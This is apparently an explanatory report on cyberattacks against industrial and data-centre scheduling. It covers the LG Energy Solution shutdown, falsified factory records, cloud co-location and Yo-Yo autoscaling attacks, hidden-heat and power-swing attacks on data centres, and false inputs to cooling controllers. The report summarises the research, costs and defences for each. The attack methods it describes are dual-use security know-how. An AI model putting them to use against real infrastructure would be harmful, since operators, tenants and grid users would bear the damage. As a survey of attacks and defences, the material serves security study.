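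The battery maker LG Energy Solution detected an attack early on Sunday, 6 December 2026, and cut off its networks in South Korea and abroad, which halted all 15 of its plants. *Battery giant LG Energy Solution restarts some factories after cyberattack halts production* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that seven plants, all in the United States, were running again by Monday. Thirteen were running by Tuesday morning, according to *LG Energy Solution shutdown exposes cyber risks of connected factories* (Lee, 2026).

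The company told the news agency Yonhap that the malware had never activated. Its investigation had so far found no sign that the intruders had controlled any factory equipment. If that is correct, the company's precaution caused the entire stoppage. Lee cites a securities firm's estimate that three days without any production could have disrupted up to 314.5 billion won ($238 million) in revenue, though the real figure should be smaller because the plants restarted in stages.

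A supplier may have been involved here too. LG CNS, which provides computer services to the LG group, noticed suspicious activity the same weekend in a remote-work system used by employees of several LG companies. Antoniuk writes that it is unclear whether the two incidents are connected.

Shutting everything down is understandable when nobody yet knows how far an intruder has got. The German manufacturer Schmersal did it in May 2020, before any damage had occurred. According to Panel Builder & Systems Integrator's *Cybercrime* (2020), the company was warned that criminals were about to attack, and within 90 minutes it took its worldwide network offline, including the ERP software, production and automated storage.

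Attackers can also stop a factory by attacking an outside service it depends on. In 2025, attackers twice overloaded the Russian government's system for tracking animal products, whose electronic certificates meat plants needed to accept deliveries. Ginter, Hale and Walhof (2026) write in *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* that some plants switched to printed certificates and kept working, but others were too automated to do so and stopped for days.

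### Do attackers stop plans more often than they falsify them?

The known cases suggest that they do.

| Case | What happened to the planning systems | Altered plans or records |
|---|---|---|
| Power-supply maker, 2012 | Former employee changed date, cost and purchasing data | Yes |
| Schmersal, 2020 | Company shut them down before an attack | None reported |
| JLR, 2025 | Company shut them down during an attack | None reported |
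| Russian meat plants, 2025 | Attackers overloaded an outside service | None reported |
| DELMIA Apriso users, 2025 | Attackers exploited the MES | Unknown |
| LG Energy Solution, 2026 | Company cut off its networks | None reported |

Ginter and colleagues found 57 cyberattacks in 2025 that had physical consequences in industry and infrastructure, down from 76 in 2024. They attribute most of these attacks to ransomware and note that many ransomware attacks damage only office computers but still stop production. SecurityBrief UK reports that the security company Dragos counted 3,300 industrial organisations hit by ransomware in 2025, more than two-thirds of them manufacturers.

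Criminals seeking a ransom have reason to prefer stopping a factory to slowing it unnoticed, because a stopped factory loses money every hour and may pay to restart. Stopping a plant also takes less knowledge. An intruder can encrypt a scheduling database without understanding its records, but to cause the 3.5-hour error in the example, they would have to know all three jobs and both machines. A competitor or a hostile government might think a hidden slowdown worth the effort, because a plant that runs 15% slow for a year loses more production than one that stops for a month.

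These counts would look much the same, however, if quiet falsification were fairly common. Suppose that in one year attackers stop 100 factories and falsify schedules in 20, and that investigators recognise every stoppage but only one falsification in 20. The records will show 100 stoppages and one falsification, although the true ratio is five to one. The real counts are biased in the same way, because Ginter and colleagues include only publicly reported attacks that they can confirm with high confidence. A falsified schedule that wastes two hours a day would almost never meet that standard, and they say that their total is an underestimate. Ginter and colleagues also assume that most attacks with no known culprit are ransomware, partly because no public evidence contradicts this, which is a weak reason.

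Factories are poorly placed to find such attacks. According to a daily.dev summary of Dragos's 2026 report, fewer than 10% of industrial networks have any security monitoring, and 82% of operators have no criteria for when an odd event should lead to a security investigation. Dragos sells such monitoring, so it has an interest in these figures. Dragos also found that several groups now study how a plant's processes work and how to disrupt them, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. An attacker would need that knowledge to create a convincing false record, though it is equally useful for breaking equipment.

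Stoppages are therefore the most common attacks that people notice, and the criminals' motives make it likely that they are the most common overall. Public data are not enough to tell by how much.

### Robot fleets in warehouses

Many factories and warehouses use mobile robots to carry material between shelves and machines. A program called a fleet manager assigns loads to the robots, plans routes that keep them out of each other's way, and sends them to charge. Its job is similar to robotaxi dispatch, but it works within a building and gets its map and orders from the company's own databases rather than from the public.

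A false record can slow a whole fleet of robots. Suppose 20 robots each take two minutes per trip, so together they make 600 trips an hour. If someone falsely marks a central aisle as closed and the detour adds 30 seconds to every trip, the fleet makes only 480 trips an hour, a fall of 20%. The robots' sensors don't detect the error because no robot enters the aisle. A person walking past would notice it immediately if they knew the aisle was marked as closed.

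There is little public evidence on attacks against fleet managers. Szvoren and colleagues' warehouse simulation tested a false obstacle on a single robot, with no fleet manager. Schmersal's shutdown took its automated storage offline along with everything else, which suggests that a company may lose the use of its warehouse in an attack on other systems. The Apriso flaws also matter here because some customers run warehouse work with that software. An intruder can stop the robots more easily than misdirect them, because robots that get no new jobs soon have nothing to do.

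### Separate networks, checked records and paper schedules

Segmentation divides a company's network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach another, and industrial security standards call for it. It is as important for limiting stoppages as for containing break-ins. If managers trust the barrier between the office and factory networks, they can disconnect the office and keep the factory running on its last good schedule. Otherwise, they may have to stop everything, as LG Energy Solution did.

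Ginter and colleagues recommend hardware that physically allows data to flow only out of the plant, so that managers can watch production but no one can send commands back through it. Ginter's employer, Waterfall Security Solutions, sells such equipment. The hardware suits monitoring better than scheduling, because new orders have to get into the plant. To limit the risk from incoming orders, the plant's software might accept only a list in a fixed format, and reject unknown products, impossible quantities and any attempt to change processing times.

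Segmentation does little against an insider or a supplier with legitimate access. Reconciliation, or comparing records with independent evidence, works no matter who made the change. For processing times, the plant can compare the recorded time with the actual time and investigate jobs that finish far too early as well as those that run late. In the two-machine example, this would expose the 3.5-hour record for a one-hour job the first time the job ran, even though the overall forecast was perfect. The actual times should come from the machine's own log, because an intruder who can edit the MES database could change both numbers there. Regular stock counts can expose false material records in the same way.

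Such checks will find many honest mistakes, because recorded times go out of date as machines wear and workers find better methods. These mistakes make an attack harder to spot. They also give a plant a reason to run the checks even if nobody attacks it, since an honest error of the same size also wastes two hours.

Manual operation limits the disruption when the software has to go offline. Staff need a recent printout of orders, stock and work instructions, and some practice in using it. Their schedule will probably be worse than the computer's, but far better than none. In the example, even the worst of the six possible job sequences takes 18 hours instead of 13. The Russian meat plants that could still handle paper certificates kept working, while fully automated ones stopped. Some processes cannot be run manually because people cannot do the calculations quickly or safely enough.

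Before switching the scheduler back on, the company has to decide which records to trust. A backup from the night before the attack can replace encrypted files, but it may contain false records, because the intruder could have been changing them for weeks. JLR and LG Energy Solution both restarted in stages. A staged restart gives staff time to count the stock and check the machines in one plant before the scheduler plans work for the next.

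## Cloud customers and web traffic that steer data-centre schedulers

An outsider usually has to break in or falsify a record to change a factory's schedule. In a shared data centre, by contrast, tenants tell the scheduler what their jobs need, and anyone who visits a tenant's website adds to the load that the tenant's autoscaler measures. An attacker can use this influence to raise a victim's bill, slow its service, or weaken its isolation by getting a job onto the same physical server.

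### How schedulers place and move jobs

Kubernetes rules out servers that cannot run a job and scores the rest. Besides processor time and memory, a tenant can specify where a job should run. Operators attach labels to servers, such as the type of processor or disk, and a tenant can require or prefer certain labels. A requirement rules out servers that don't meet it, while a preference only adds points to the scores of servers that match. Tenants can also ask for a job to run near certain jobs or away from them, for example to keep two copies of a database on separate servers in case one fails. These instructions are called affinity and anti-affinity rules.

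The standard Kubernetes scheduler normally leaves a running job where it is. If a server fails, runs out of memory or leaves the cluster, Kubernetes starts a replacement for the job on another server. Systems that manage virtual machines (software versions of complete computers, several of which can share one server) often move them between servers while they are running to even out the load.

A web visitor without an account cannot set placement rules but can trigger the autoscaler, which starts extra copies of a program. If the existing servers have no room for those copies, a second autoscaler adds servers.

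### Copying a victim's requirements

Programs on the same server share hardware such as memory caches. In a side-channel attack, a program works out a neighbour's secrets, such as encryption keys, by measuring its own use of that hardware, for example how long it takes to read from memory. The attacker first has to get a program running on the victim's server.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *REPTTACK*, showed that an ordinary customer could get a job onto a victim's server by copying the victim's placement rules. Suppose a cluster has 40 servers, and only four have the graphics chip that the victim requires. If the scheduler chose at random among eligible servers, a job without rules would have a 2.5% chance of landing on the victim's server, and a job that also required the chip would have a 25% chance. If all four servers had room, an attacker could submit four such jobs with a rule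 that they run on separate servers, and one would be certain to land on the victim's. The attacker also requests as little processor time and memory as possible, so that even a nearly full server can accept the job.

Fang and colleagues tested the attack on a 40-server Kubernetes cluster at CloudLab, a research facility. They labelled the servers at random and submitted 800 jobs, 200 of which were victims. When tenants used many placement rules, a single attack job reached its victim's server up to 60% of the time. With five attack jobs, the rate rose to as much as 80%. Further jobs added little, and the attack always missed some victims, possibly because the free capacity had changed between the victim's placement and the attacker's.

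These rates require the attacker to know or guess the victim's rules, and all tenants to share one set of labels. Large public clouds normally give each customer a separate Kubernetes cluster, and the provider chooses the physical servers it runs on. The attack is therefore better suited to a cluster that several organisations or departments share than to unrelated customers of a large public cloud. The researchers placed the attacker on the same server as the victim but did not steal any data.

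As a defence, Fang and colleagues propose that the scheduler randomly skip some label checks. In simulation, a 5% chance of skipping each check cut the success rate of a single attack job from 50% to about 10%. A small skip rate has a large effect because the scheduler checks many unsuitable servers. If 40 servers each fail one requirement, about two will pass, and the scheduler may have only a few suitable servers to choose from besides them. But with this skip rate, only about 55% of jobs got a server that met all their requirements. Fang and colleagues consider this loss of accuracy acceptable, and would have the scheduler always check any requirement that a program needs to run correctly.

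Moving jobs between servers at random as a defence can instead help attackers. Fang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the attacker's job shared a server with the victim's job for more than 80% of the victim job's lifetime. When the simulated scheduler moved jobs only to servers that met the jobs' placement rules, more frequent moves made attacks more successful, because the two jobs kept circulating among the same few servers. Moving jobs to any server in the cluster reduced the success rate.

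### Newer tests and the providers' response

More recent work focuses on serverless computing, in which a customer uploads a small program, called a function, and the provider decides when and where to run it. In *Bit of a Close Talker*, Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) tested Microsoft's Azure Functions with two of their own accounts, one as attacker and one as victim. The attacking account ran 64 functions in bursts, which spread across 230 servers on average. In all five attempts, the attacking account shared at least one server with the victim. The experiments cost less than $25 in total.

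Microsoft did not classify this as a vulnerability and replied that it already had defences against side channels. Sharing a server leaks nothing by itself, so the risk depends on how well those defences work. Other providers' defences have had gaps. Zhao and Fletcher (2024) carried out a complete attack across customer accounts on Google Cloud Run, against a vulnerable version of a digital-signature program. In 2025 Google and Amazon patched the software that separates virtual machines to stop another leak, and Google paid the researchers who found it more than $150,000, according to Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025).

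It is unclear how much harder it has become to reach a chosen victim. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-tenant Public Clouds* (2015) found it simple and cheap on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. *Everywhere All at Once* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes it as especially hard now, because data centres have grown and customers use private networks. The Azure result shows it can still be cheap on at least one large service.

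Fang and colleagues recommend more randomness, but Shao and colleagues found that a fully random scheduler is unsafe. If the victim is on one of N servers and the attacker makes a random placements, the chance of meeting is:

1 − (1 − 1/N)^a

If a scheduler places each job at random on one of 100 servers, an attacker has a 1% chance of landing on the victim's server with one job, about 40% with 50 jobs and 87% with 200. Random placement makes it less useful for an attacker to know the rules that place the victim's jobs, but it also lets someone with many jobs reach every part of the cluster.

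Shao and colleagues propose a scheduler called Double-Dip, which keeps each customer's jobs on servers that the customer already uses. When those are full, it picks the server with the fewest different customers. In a simulation with 100 servers and ten attacking accounts, the attack success rate was 12% with Double-Dip and 78% with a scheduler modelled on Google Cloud Run. With 50 accounts, the rates were 31% and 100%. Serverless computing stays fast by reusing programs that are already running, and Double-Dip barely reduced this reuse.

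### Bursts of traffic that waste capacity

An attacker can harm a website without sharing a server with it, by sending fake visits that trigger its autoscaler. In an ordinary flood of fake visits, the autoscaler adds servers until the site works normally again, but the site's owner pays for them. *DDoS attack on cloud auto-scaling mechanisms* (Bremler-Barr, Brosh and Sides, 2017) describes a "Yo-Yo" attack, which sends the fake visits in bursts so that the autoscaler repeatedly adds and removes servers. Each burst slows the site until new servers are ready, and those servers then stand idle until the autoscaler removes them.

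Ben David and Bremler-Barr, in *Kubernetes Autoscaling* (2021), tested the attack on Google's Kubernetes service. The system waited one minute before adding copies of the program but five minutes before removing them. New servers took about two minutes to start, and the system kept idle servers for ten minutes. The following timeline applies these delays to a site that grows from its normal four servers to 32, as theirs did.

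| Minute | Fake traffic | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts | Four servers struggle with the load and responses slow down |
| 1 | Continues | The autoscaler requests more copies, then more servers |
| 4 | Stops | All 28 extra servers are ready but have nothing to do |
| 9 | Off | The autoscaler removes the extra copies |
| 19 | Off | The extra servers start to shut down |
| 22 | Starts again | Four servers face the next burst |

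The extra servers stand idle for about 17 minutes in each cycle:

28 servers × 17 minutes = 476 server-minutes ≈ 8 server-hours

Four minutes of traffic therefore waste about eight server-hours. If a server costs five cents an hour, the attack wastes about $26 a day. At a site a hundred times larger, both the loss and the traffic the attacker needs would be a hundred times greater.

In the experiment, Ben David and Bremler-Barr used longer bursts, lasting ten minutes with 20-minute breaks between them. During each burst, the attacker added 20 times the site's normal traffic. The table compares the results with those of a steady flood of the same strength and those of the same bursts against plain virtual machines.

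| Attack | Average fake traffic, relative to normal | Extra servers, relative to normal | Extra response time, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady flood on Kubernetes | 20 times | 7 times | 0.75 times |
| Yo-Yo on Kubernetes | 6.7 times | 5 times | 1.15 times |
| Yo-Yo on virtual machines | 6.7 times | 5 times | 1.66 times |

The steady flood cost the victim more in total, but the Yo-Yo attack wasted about twice as much capacity per fake visit and slowed the site more. Kubernetes was less affected than plain virtual machines because it could start new copies within seconds on servers that still had room.

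An attacker can also aim only to slow a site or only to raise its owner's costs. Cohen Gadol (2016), in *DDoS and Cloud Auto-Scaling Mechanism*, calculated that bursts slightly too short to trigger the autoscaler would slow a site without adding servers. To raise costs, an attacker could send an initial longer burst, then short bursts frequent enough to prevent the removal of servers. In the paper's example, this would cost the owner as much as a steady flood but use about half the traffic. Both versions need more precise timing than the basic attack. In serverless computing, where customers pay for each use of a function, attackers can raise the bill without slowing the service, which *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) calls "denial of wallet".

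### Detecting the bursts

Ben David and Bremler-Barr trained a program to recognise the attack from response times, processor load, and the number of copies and servers. Their best method, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees. It detected every attack in the test data, and 89% of its alarms were correct. But the data included only 21 attack samples, so one or two errors would change these figures noticeably. The method also needs at least three full cycles, or 90 minutes at the experiment's usual timing.

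The ordinary traffic in the test was continuous and much lighter than the attacks. A real shop also gets sudden rushes of customers, and a detector trained without examples of them may flag those customers as attackers. Chamberlain, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Kubernetes Autoscaling for Economic Denial of Sustainability*, argue that the regular Yo-Yo pattern is easy to spot and that a more sophisticated attacker would avoid it. They simulated an attacker who adds fake visits to natural peaks in traffic. Under per-minute billing, the strongest attack raised the charge to 2.63 times its normal level when customer traffic came in waves.

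Chamberlain and colleagues also tested an autoscaler that skips half of its decisions at random, which makes it harder to predict. Compared with the standard autoscaler, it cut charges by about 9% without an attack and 7% during the weakest attack, and few requests failed. During the strongest attack, it raised charges by 1%.

Another option is to filter visitors before they reach the autoscaler. The thesis *Implementation of an approach to mitigate Yo-Yo attack in cloud auto-scaling mechanism* tested a system on Amazon's cloud that delays untrusted traffic.

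### Can one tenant's load move another tenant's work?

Vie and colleagues argue that heavy load from a rented machine can alter a data centre's plans for moving work. Whether it can depends on the scheduler. Kubernetes places jobs by the capacity they request, so extra load within a running job does not normally cause neighbouring jobs to be moved. A scheduler that balances measured load is more vulnerable.

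Suppose a scheduler moves a virtual machine off any server that exceeds 80% load. An attacker with a virtual machine on a server at 70% load could trigger a move by suddenly using another 15% of the server's capacity. But the scheduler may well move the attacker's own machine. Even if it moves the victim's, the victim may run faster on a less crowded server. To show that the attack is useful, researchers would have to measure how often the victim moves and how much each move slows it down.

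The Yo-Yo test shows that outside load can cause a scheduler to move running work. When traffic fell and Kubernetes removed servers, it sometimes had to restart a working copy of the website elsewhere, and some requests failed. The test does not show that a tenant can displace another tenant's work, because the work that moved belonged to the website under attack and moved because the cluster was shrinking.

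### Quotas, dedicated machines and smoothing

The right defence depends on which harm the victim most wants to avoid.

| Defence | Effect on the bill | Effect on performance | Effect on isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the victim's servers | Caps the loss | Site slows once it reaches the limit | None |
| Limit on each customer's jobs | Little | Less load from any one neighbour | Attacker needs more accounts |
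| Dedicated machines | Higher fixed cost | No slowdown from neighbours' jobs | No other customers on the server |
| Smoothed load readings | Fewer needless additions | Slower response to real surges | None |

A limit on the number of servers caps the bill but makes the service slower during an attack. If the site in the timeline could have only ten servers, the attack would waste far less money, but customers would face slow pages throughout every burst. Cohen Gadol recommends adding capacity early and removing it slowly, which reduces the slowdowns but raises the bill.

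Smoothing averages out short bursts. In the migration example, a two-minute burst of 15 percentage points raises a ten-minute average by only three points, from 70% to 73%, so the system moves nothing. An attacker can use longer bursts instead, but these cost more and are easier to notice.

Better job placement helps isolate customers from attackers but does little to prevent slowdowns. In *Kumo*, Shao, Khasawneh and colleagues (2026) simulated a serverless cloud with 512 servers and found that the choice of scheduler changed an attacker's chance of sharing a server with a victim by orders of magnitude. Slowdowns from overload depended mostly on total capacity, job duration and queue size.

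Dedicated machines are the surest way to keep strangers off a server, but they are expensive for small customers. The Azure study compared prices for a service that handles 30 million requests a year. On Amazon's cloud, serverless computing would cost about $17 a month and the cheapest dedicated server $323. On Microsoft's, the figures were $33 and $444. A dedicated server also doesn't protect against fake web traffic, and it still shares the building's power and cooling with other tenants.

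## Computing loads and false readings that strain power and cooling

Tenants share the building's power and cooling, so one can disturb the others by drawing a lot of power at a bad moment. Someone who can alter the cooling system's measurements may be able to cause similar trouble without being a tenant.

### Why operators oversell power

Adding capacity can cost tens of millions of dollars and interrupt service, as Xu and colleagues point out, so operators rely on tenants not all needing their power at once. *Heat Behind the Meter* (Shao, Islam and Ren, 2021) cites an average power oversubscription of 47% at Facebook.

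Suppose a building can supply 1,000 kW and its operator has sold 1,300 kW, including 130 kW to one tenant. The table shows the building's total load.

| Other tenants' use of what they bought | This tenant uses 65% | This tenant uses 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 845 kW | 891 kW |
| 75% | 962 kW | 1,008 kW |

Running at full power takes the tenant over the limit only when the others are busy, so a malicious tenant has to know when that is. *Ohm's Law in Data Centers* (Islam and Ren, 2018) proposed estimating the others' power use from the voltage in the shared wiring, which drops slightly as their servers draw more current. In a later 24-hour test on real servers, the estimates were usually within a few per cent.

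Xu, Wang and colleagues warned in *Power Attack* (2014) that malicious workloads could cause outages in oversubscribed data centres. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics replied in *How to protect your data center against a power attack* that overselling power and cooling was normal. It accepted that many data centres could in theory overload part of their power system, but said simple steps would protect them.

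The operator's first protection is a power cap, which slows processors when the load nears the limit. If the cap fails, a circuit breaker cuts the power. Breakers tolerate short spikes, but an overload that lasts several minutes can trip them. Some operators also plan ahead by moving non-urgent work to quieter hours or another site.

### Heat produced and heat removed

Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat. The temperature rises when the servers produce more heat than the cooling removes:

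warming per second = (heat produced − heat removed) ÷ heat capacity

Suppose a small server room has a heat capacity of 48 kilojoules per °C, meaning it takes 48 kilojoules to warm the room by 1°C. Its servers produce 9 kW of heat, but its air conditioner can remove only 8 kW. The surplus 1 kW adds one kilojoule per second, so the room warms by 1°C every 48 seconds and by 5°C in four minutes.

Shao, Islam and Ren found a similar rate when they simulated a small shared site with 8 kW of cooling. One extra kilowatt raised the temperature of the air entering the servers from 27°C to 32°C in less than four minutes. The attacker is a tenant who brings in servers with built-in batteries. The operator estimates heat from metered power, so it misses the heat from battery power. The attacker rents 10% of the site's capacity and can add 1 kW of hidden heat for 12 minutes before recharging the batteries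 for an hour.

| Temperature of air entering the servers | Response in the study |
|---|---|
| 27°C | Normal operation |
| Above 32°C for two minutes | All servers must cut power to 60% of their maximum for five minutes |
| 45°C | Automatic shutdown |

Attacks at random times never triggered the 60% cap. A program that learned to wait for heavy load and a well-charged battery kept the site in a thermal emergency for more than 3% of the simulated year, or over 260 hours. Service for the other tenants slowed during these periods but did not stop. Shao, Islam and Ren estimate that this would cost the tenants more than $60,000 a year. At the study's prices, the attacker would spend about $20,000 in the first year, mostly on servers.

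A stronger attack, with 3 kW of hidden heat, raised the temperature to 45°C despite the cap because the batteries kept supplying extra power. The researchers checked their temperature model against 14 real servers but only simulated the year of attacks. They acknowledge that an operator could stop the attack fairly easily by checking for batteries when tenants move in, or detect it by measuring the temperature and flow of the air leaving each server.

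### Where the 2% claim comes from

Saridou and colleagues write in their 2021 survey that a thermal attack on 2% of servers can "dramatically affect" conditions in the whole data centre. The claim comes from *Reduced Cooling Redundancy*, a 2018 conference paper by Gao, Xu and colleagues, although the survey cites the later journal version.

Gao and colleagues measured one real server and simulated the rest of the room. On that server, they compared programs that kept the processor equally busy. One used almost 70 W more than another, and the exhaust temperatures differed by about 6°C. Software that balances work only by how busy each processor is would treat these programs as equivalent.

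The simulated room had 1,280 air-cooled servers. The researchers assumed a controller that kept the supplied air as warm as possible without letting the air entering any server exceed 25°C. They noted that most data centres at the time could not control temperatures this precisely.

| Servers under attack | Share of the room | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6% | Cooling cost rises by about 5–20% |
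| 50 | 3.9% | Cooling cost rises by up to 58% |
| 30–50 in the worst positions | 2.3–3.9% | Local cooling failure |
| About 400 at random | 31% | Local cooling failure |

The 2% claim therefore rests mainly on higher cooling costs. Saridou and colleagues also say that a thermal attack can cause "a complete meltdown", a much stronger claim than this evidence supports. In the simulated failure that Gao and colleagues describe in detail, ten servers shut down and the cooling system then recovered.

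The electricity used for cooling rises by more than the added heat alone would suggest. Twenty servers can add only about 5 kW to a room that uses 128 kW even when every server is idle, but a single hot spot forces the controller to send colder air to the whole room. By the study's formula, each unit of electricity removes 3.2 units of heat when the supplied air is at 20°C but only 2.2 units at 16°C, so removing the same heat takes 44% more electricity at 16°C.

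The attacker also has to get jobs onto servers in the worst positions, such as the top of a rack where hot air collects. Gao and colleagues suggest that someone could work out the layout from public documents or long observation, but did not test this. At the prices they used, 50 dedicated servers cost $92 an hour and 400 cost $736.

Running a room warmer saves energy but makes the attack easier. Raising the supplied air from 16°C to 17°C halved the number of servers an attacker needed. As a defence, Gao and colleagues tested a scheduler that considered temperature and position when placing jobs. It cooled the hottest spot by more than 1°C, enough to keep it below the limit, but they expect a much larger attack would still succeed.

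These results may not apply to newer data centres that cool their processors with liquid, where less hot air reaches neighbouring servers. However, densely packed equipment can heat up faster if the cooling is inadequate.

### Rented computers that swing together

A data centre can disturb the power grid even when its average load is normal. *Rented Oscillations* (Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies AI training jobs whose power use repeatedly rises while the processors compute and falls while they wait for data. In the paper's model, power drops by about 47% during the waits. A well-tuned job on the same hardware draws almost constant power.

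These swings mostly cancel out when many jobs run independently. If 100 jobs each swing by 1 MW at unrelated times, the total typically swings by about 10 MW, because the combined swing grows with the square root of the number of jobs. If all 100 rise and fall together, the total swings by 100 MW. Jobs with different periods drift in and out of step, while jobs with the same period stay as aligned as they were at the start.

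Large swings can therefore happen by accident. In one modelled data centre, the total load swung by 12% of its average when many jobs with different rhythms shared it, by 29% when three uncoordinated jobs used 40% of the power, and by 58% when a single job did all the training. Alexakis and colleagues also cite a real data centre that caused sustained oscillations on the network of the US utility Dominion Energy.

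An attacker would rent many machines in one region and run synchronised, deliberately inefficient training jobs. Each job would look like the work of an ordinary, careless customer. Rental quotas limit how much one customer can use, so the attacker would need false identities or stolen payment cards to open many accounts. Alexakis and colleagues say the attacker rents a "significant share" of the data centre but don't give a percentage. In their main test of the effect on the grid, the attacker controls all the computers.

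| Test | Hardware or simulation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One graphics processor (GPU) | Hardware | Power followed the intended rhythm well up to about two cycles a second, and less well up to five |
| Part of one of the world's 20 fastest supercomputers | Hardware, using ordinary processors | Voltage varied by 0.2 V at a laboratory about 1 km away |
| 420 MW data centre on a standard test grid | Simulation | One generator's swing was about nine times larger than a simpler model predicted |
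| 1 GW data centre on a model of the Saudi grid | 20 real servers connected to a simulated grid | Load ranged from about 0.7 to 1.4 GW, including brief spikes |

In the last test, the 20 servers used at most 9 kW, and the researchers multiplied their measured load by more than 100,000. The scaled load kept the timing of real equipment, but the test could not show whether a gigawatt of rented machines would stay synchronised or how a real data centre's batteries would respond. The supercomputer test showed that a swing in load can spread beyond the building, but the effect was small.

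The large response in the standard test grid came from the generators' own controls. These controls normally damp swings, but only up to a limit. On the most exposed generator, one control reached its limit when the data centre's load swung by about 5 MW, and another at about 70 MW. For the test that produced the ninefold response, the researchers had also reduced this generator's inertia, its natural resistance to changes in speed.

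To produce even the 5 MW swing with a 47% drop in power, an attacker would need about 11 MW of synchronised computing. That is roughly 9,000 GPUs if each GPU and its share of the server use 1.2 kW. The attacker could spread them over several sites in a region, but would still have to get past many quotas and payment checks.

The simulated attack did not cause a blackout. In the Saudi model, the frequency at one generator typically varied by 0.067 Hz, about 0.1% of the grid's 60 Hz. Alexakis and colleagues argue that persistent swings could make generators disconnect, but did not show this.

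Their proposed defence measures how much each job adds to the total power swing, then slows the jobs to a shared rhythm, or multiples of it, and staggers them so that some use more power while others use less. With 100 simulated jobs in step, this reduced the typical swing from 30.7 to 4.6 MW. In the test with real servers, the software detected the attack within one cycle, and the load's swing fell by 84%. In another simulation, of two data centres in different cities, the defence made one centre's job run 6% slower.

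The defence works only if the operator can delay tenants' jobs. That was easy in the experiment, where the researchers controlled every server, but an attacker who rents whole machines could refuse to cooperate. The operator would then have to limit or cut the power. Alexakis and colleagues suggest requiring tenants to declare training jobs in advance and checking power use for undeclared ones. These rules would have to apply to honest customers too, because their inefficient jobs can look identical to an attack.

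### Cooling systems that plan ahead

A predictive cooling controller estimates how much heat the servers will produce over the next few hours, and may also use weather forecasts and electricity prices. It looks for the cheapest sequence of fan, pump and chiller settings that keeps temperatures within limits, and updates this plan as new measurements come in.

In 2018, Google described such a system in its own data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict the effects of different settings. The system chose the most efficient settings that met its safety limits, and a local controller checked them again before applying them. Staff could switch back to ordinary control at any time. Meta reported in 2024 that a learned controller had reduced fan energy by 20% in a pilot.

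False readings can mislead both simple and predictive controllers. If a sensor reads 2°C too low, a controller set to 25°C will hold the air at 27°C. In *Automated Adversary Emulation for Cyber-Physical Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattacharya, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) simulated this kind of attack on a simple controller for one zone of a building. The attacker falsified temperature readings by up to 2°C and pushed the zone outside its comfort range of 23 to 25°C.

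To reach the sensor, the simulated attacker had to break into other equipment on the building's network, which took eight to eleven steps on average. But Bhattacharya and colleagues set each break-in's chance of success themselves, so these figures do not measure how hard a real building's network would be to enter. An error of 2°C would also matter less in a server room than in an office. In the small shared site, for example, the air could warm by 5°C before the operator reduced power.

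*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) tested a learned controller that decides when to charge and discharge a building's battery. Its inputs include temperature, sunlight and electricity prices, with forecasts for up to 24 hours ahead. The table shows the building's electricity use in simulation, where 1.00 is the amount used without the controller.

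| Attack on the inputs | Electricity use |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Force any different action | 0.91–0.93 |
| Make small changes aimed at swapping charging and discharging | 0.96 |
| Force the worst action every time | 3.27 |

The second attack changed about 99% of the controller's decisions but had little effect, because charging slightly more or less than planned costs little. Similarly, in Kortmann and Cramer's factory simulations, a false price forecast did real damage only when it made expensive hours look cheap. The most harmful attack on the battery controller was easy to spot because it changed temperature readings by several degrees each time.

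A version of the controller that could choose any charging rate was more vulnerable than this one, which had 20 fixed options. The same small changes raised that version's electricity use to 1.24. The attacker in these tests could alter the inputs and read the controller's internal settings. An attacker who had seen only past inputs and decisions could train a copy of the controller and use it to plan the attack, but needed larger changes for a similar effect.

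Neither study tested the cooling of a data centre, where both the safety limits and the speed of warming are different.

### Access through sensors, building networks and forecasts

An attacker could feed false information to a cooling controller by three routes.

| Route | Access level | What the attacker could change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature sensors | Radio proximity, or insider or supplier | One or more local readings |
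| Building-management network | Network intruder | Many readings, or the commands to fans and chillers |
| Weather or price service | Network intruder at the service or on the connection to it | Forecasts used for planning |

Saridou and colleagues write that attackers can "easily" take control of wireless temperature sensors because these have little computing power and unreliable connections, but they did not test this. Changing one reading may achieve little, since the operator can compare it with nearby sensors. Their proposal includes such a check, which flags a sensor if its reading differs too much from the median of its neighbours. An intruder who can alter every reading in an aisle could get past this check.

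The building-management network gives an attacker more control. Broda-Milian and colleagues note that someone already inside the local network can alter messages in two common industrial protocols. That intruder may not need to deceive the planner, because a direct command to stop a fan or chiller takes effect faster than a false temperature reading.

In March 2022 the US agencies CISA and the Department of Energy warned that attackers had gained access to internet-connected backup power units, often through unchanged default passwords. Earlier that year the security company Cyble reported that more than 20,000 data-centre management systems, including cooling and backup-power controls, were exposed to the internet. The number of vulnerable systems may be much smaller, because an exposed login page does not by itself let an attacker in.

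In 2016 a flood of internet traffic disrupted the heating controls of two apartment buildings in Lappeenranta, Finland. The controllers kept restarting, and residents lost heating. The attackers did not need to know how the heating was planned, and similar traffic could affect a data centre whose controllers can be reached from the internet.

Other well-known cases are weaker evidence of a threat to cooling. Korolov (2018), in *Data Center Infrastructure, the Often-Overlooked Security Risk*, mentions the breach at the American retailer Target, which involved a heating and cooling contractor. The intruders used the contractor's login to reach payment data, not to change temperatures. Saridou and colleagues cite ransomware at the data-centre company CyrusOne but do not say it affected cooling.

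False forecasts would usually cost money before they caused overheating. Suppose a data centre chills water overnight, when electricity is cheap, to use the next afternoon. If a false forecast of a cool day leads the controller to skip this, the chillers have to run in the afternoon, when electricity costs more. The room stays cool as long as the chillers can handle the full load, but a site that depends on stored cold water for its hottest hours could overheat.

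### Protection when the plan is wrong

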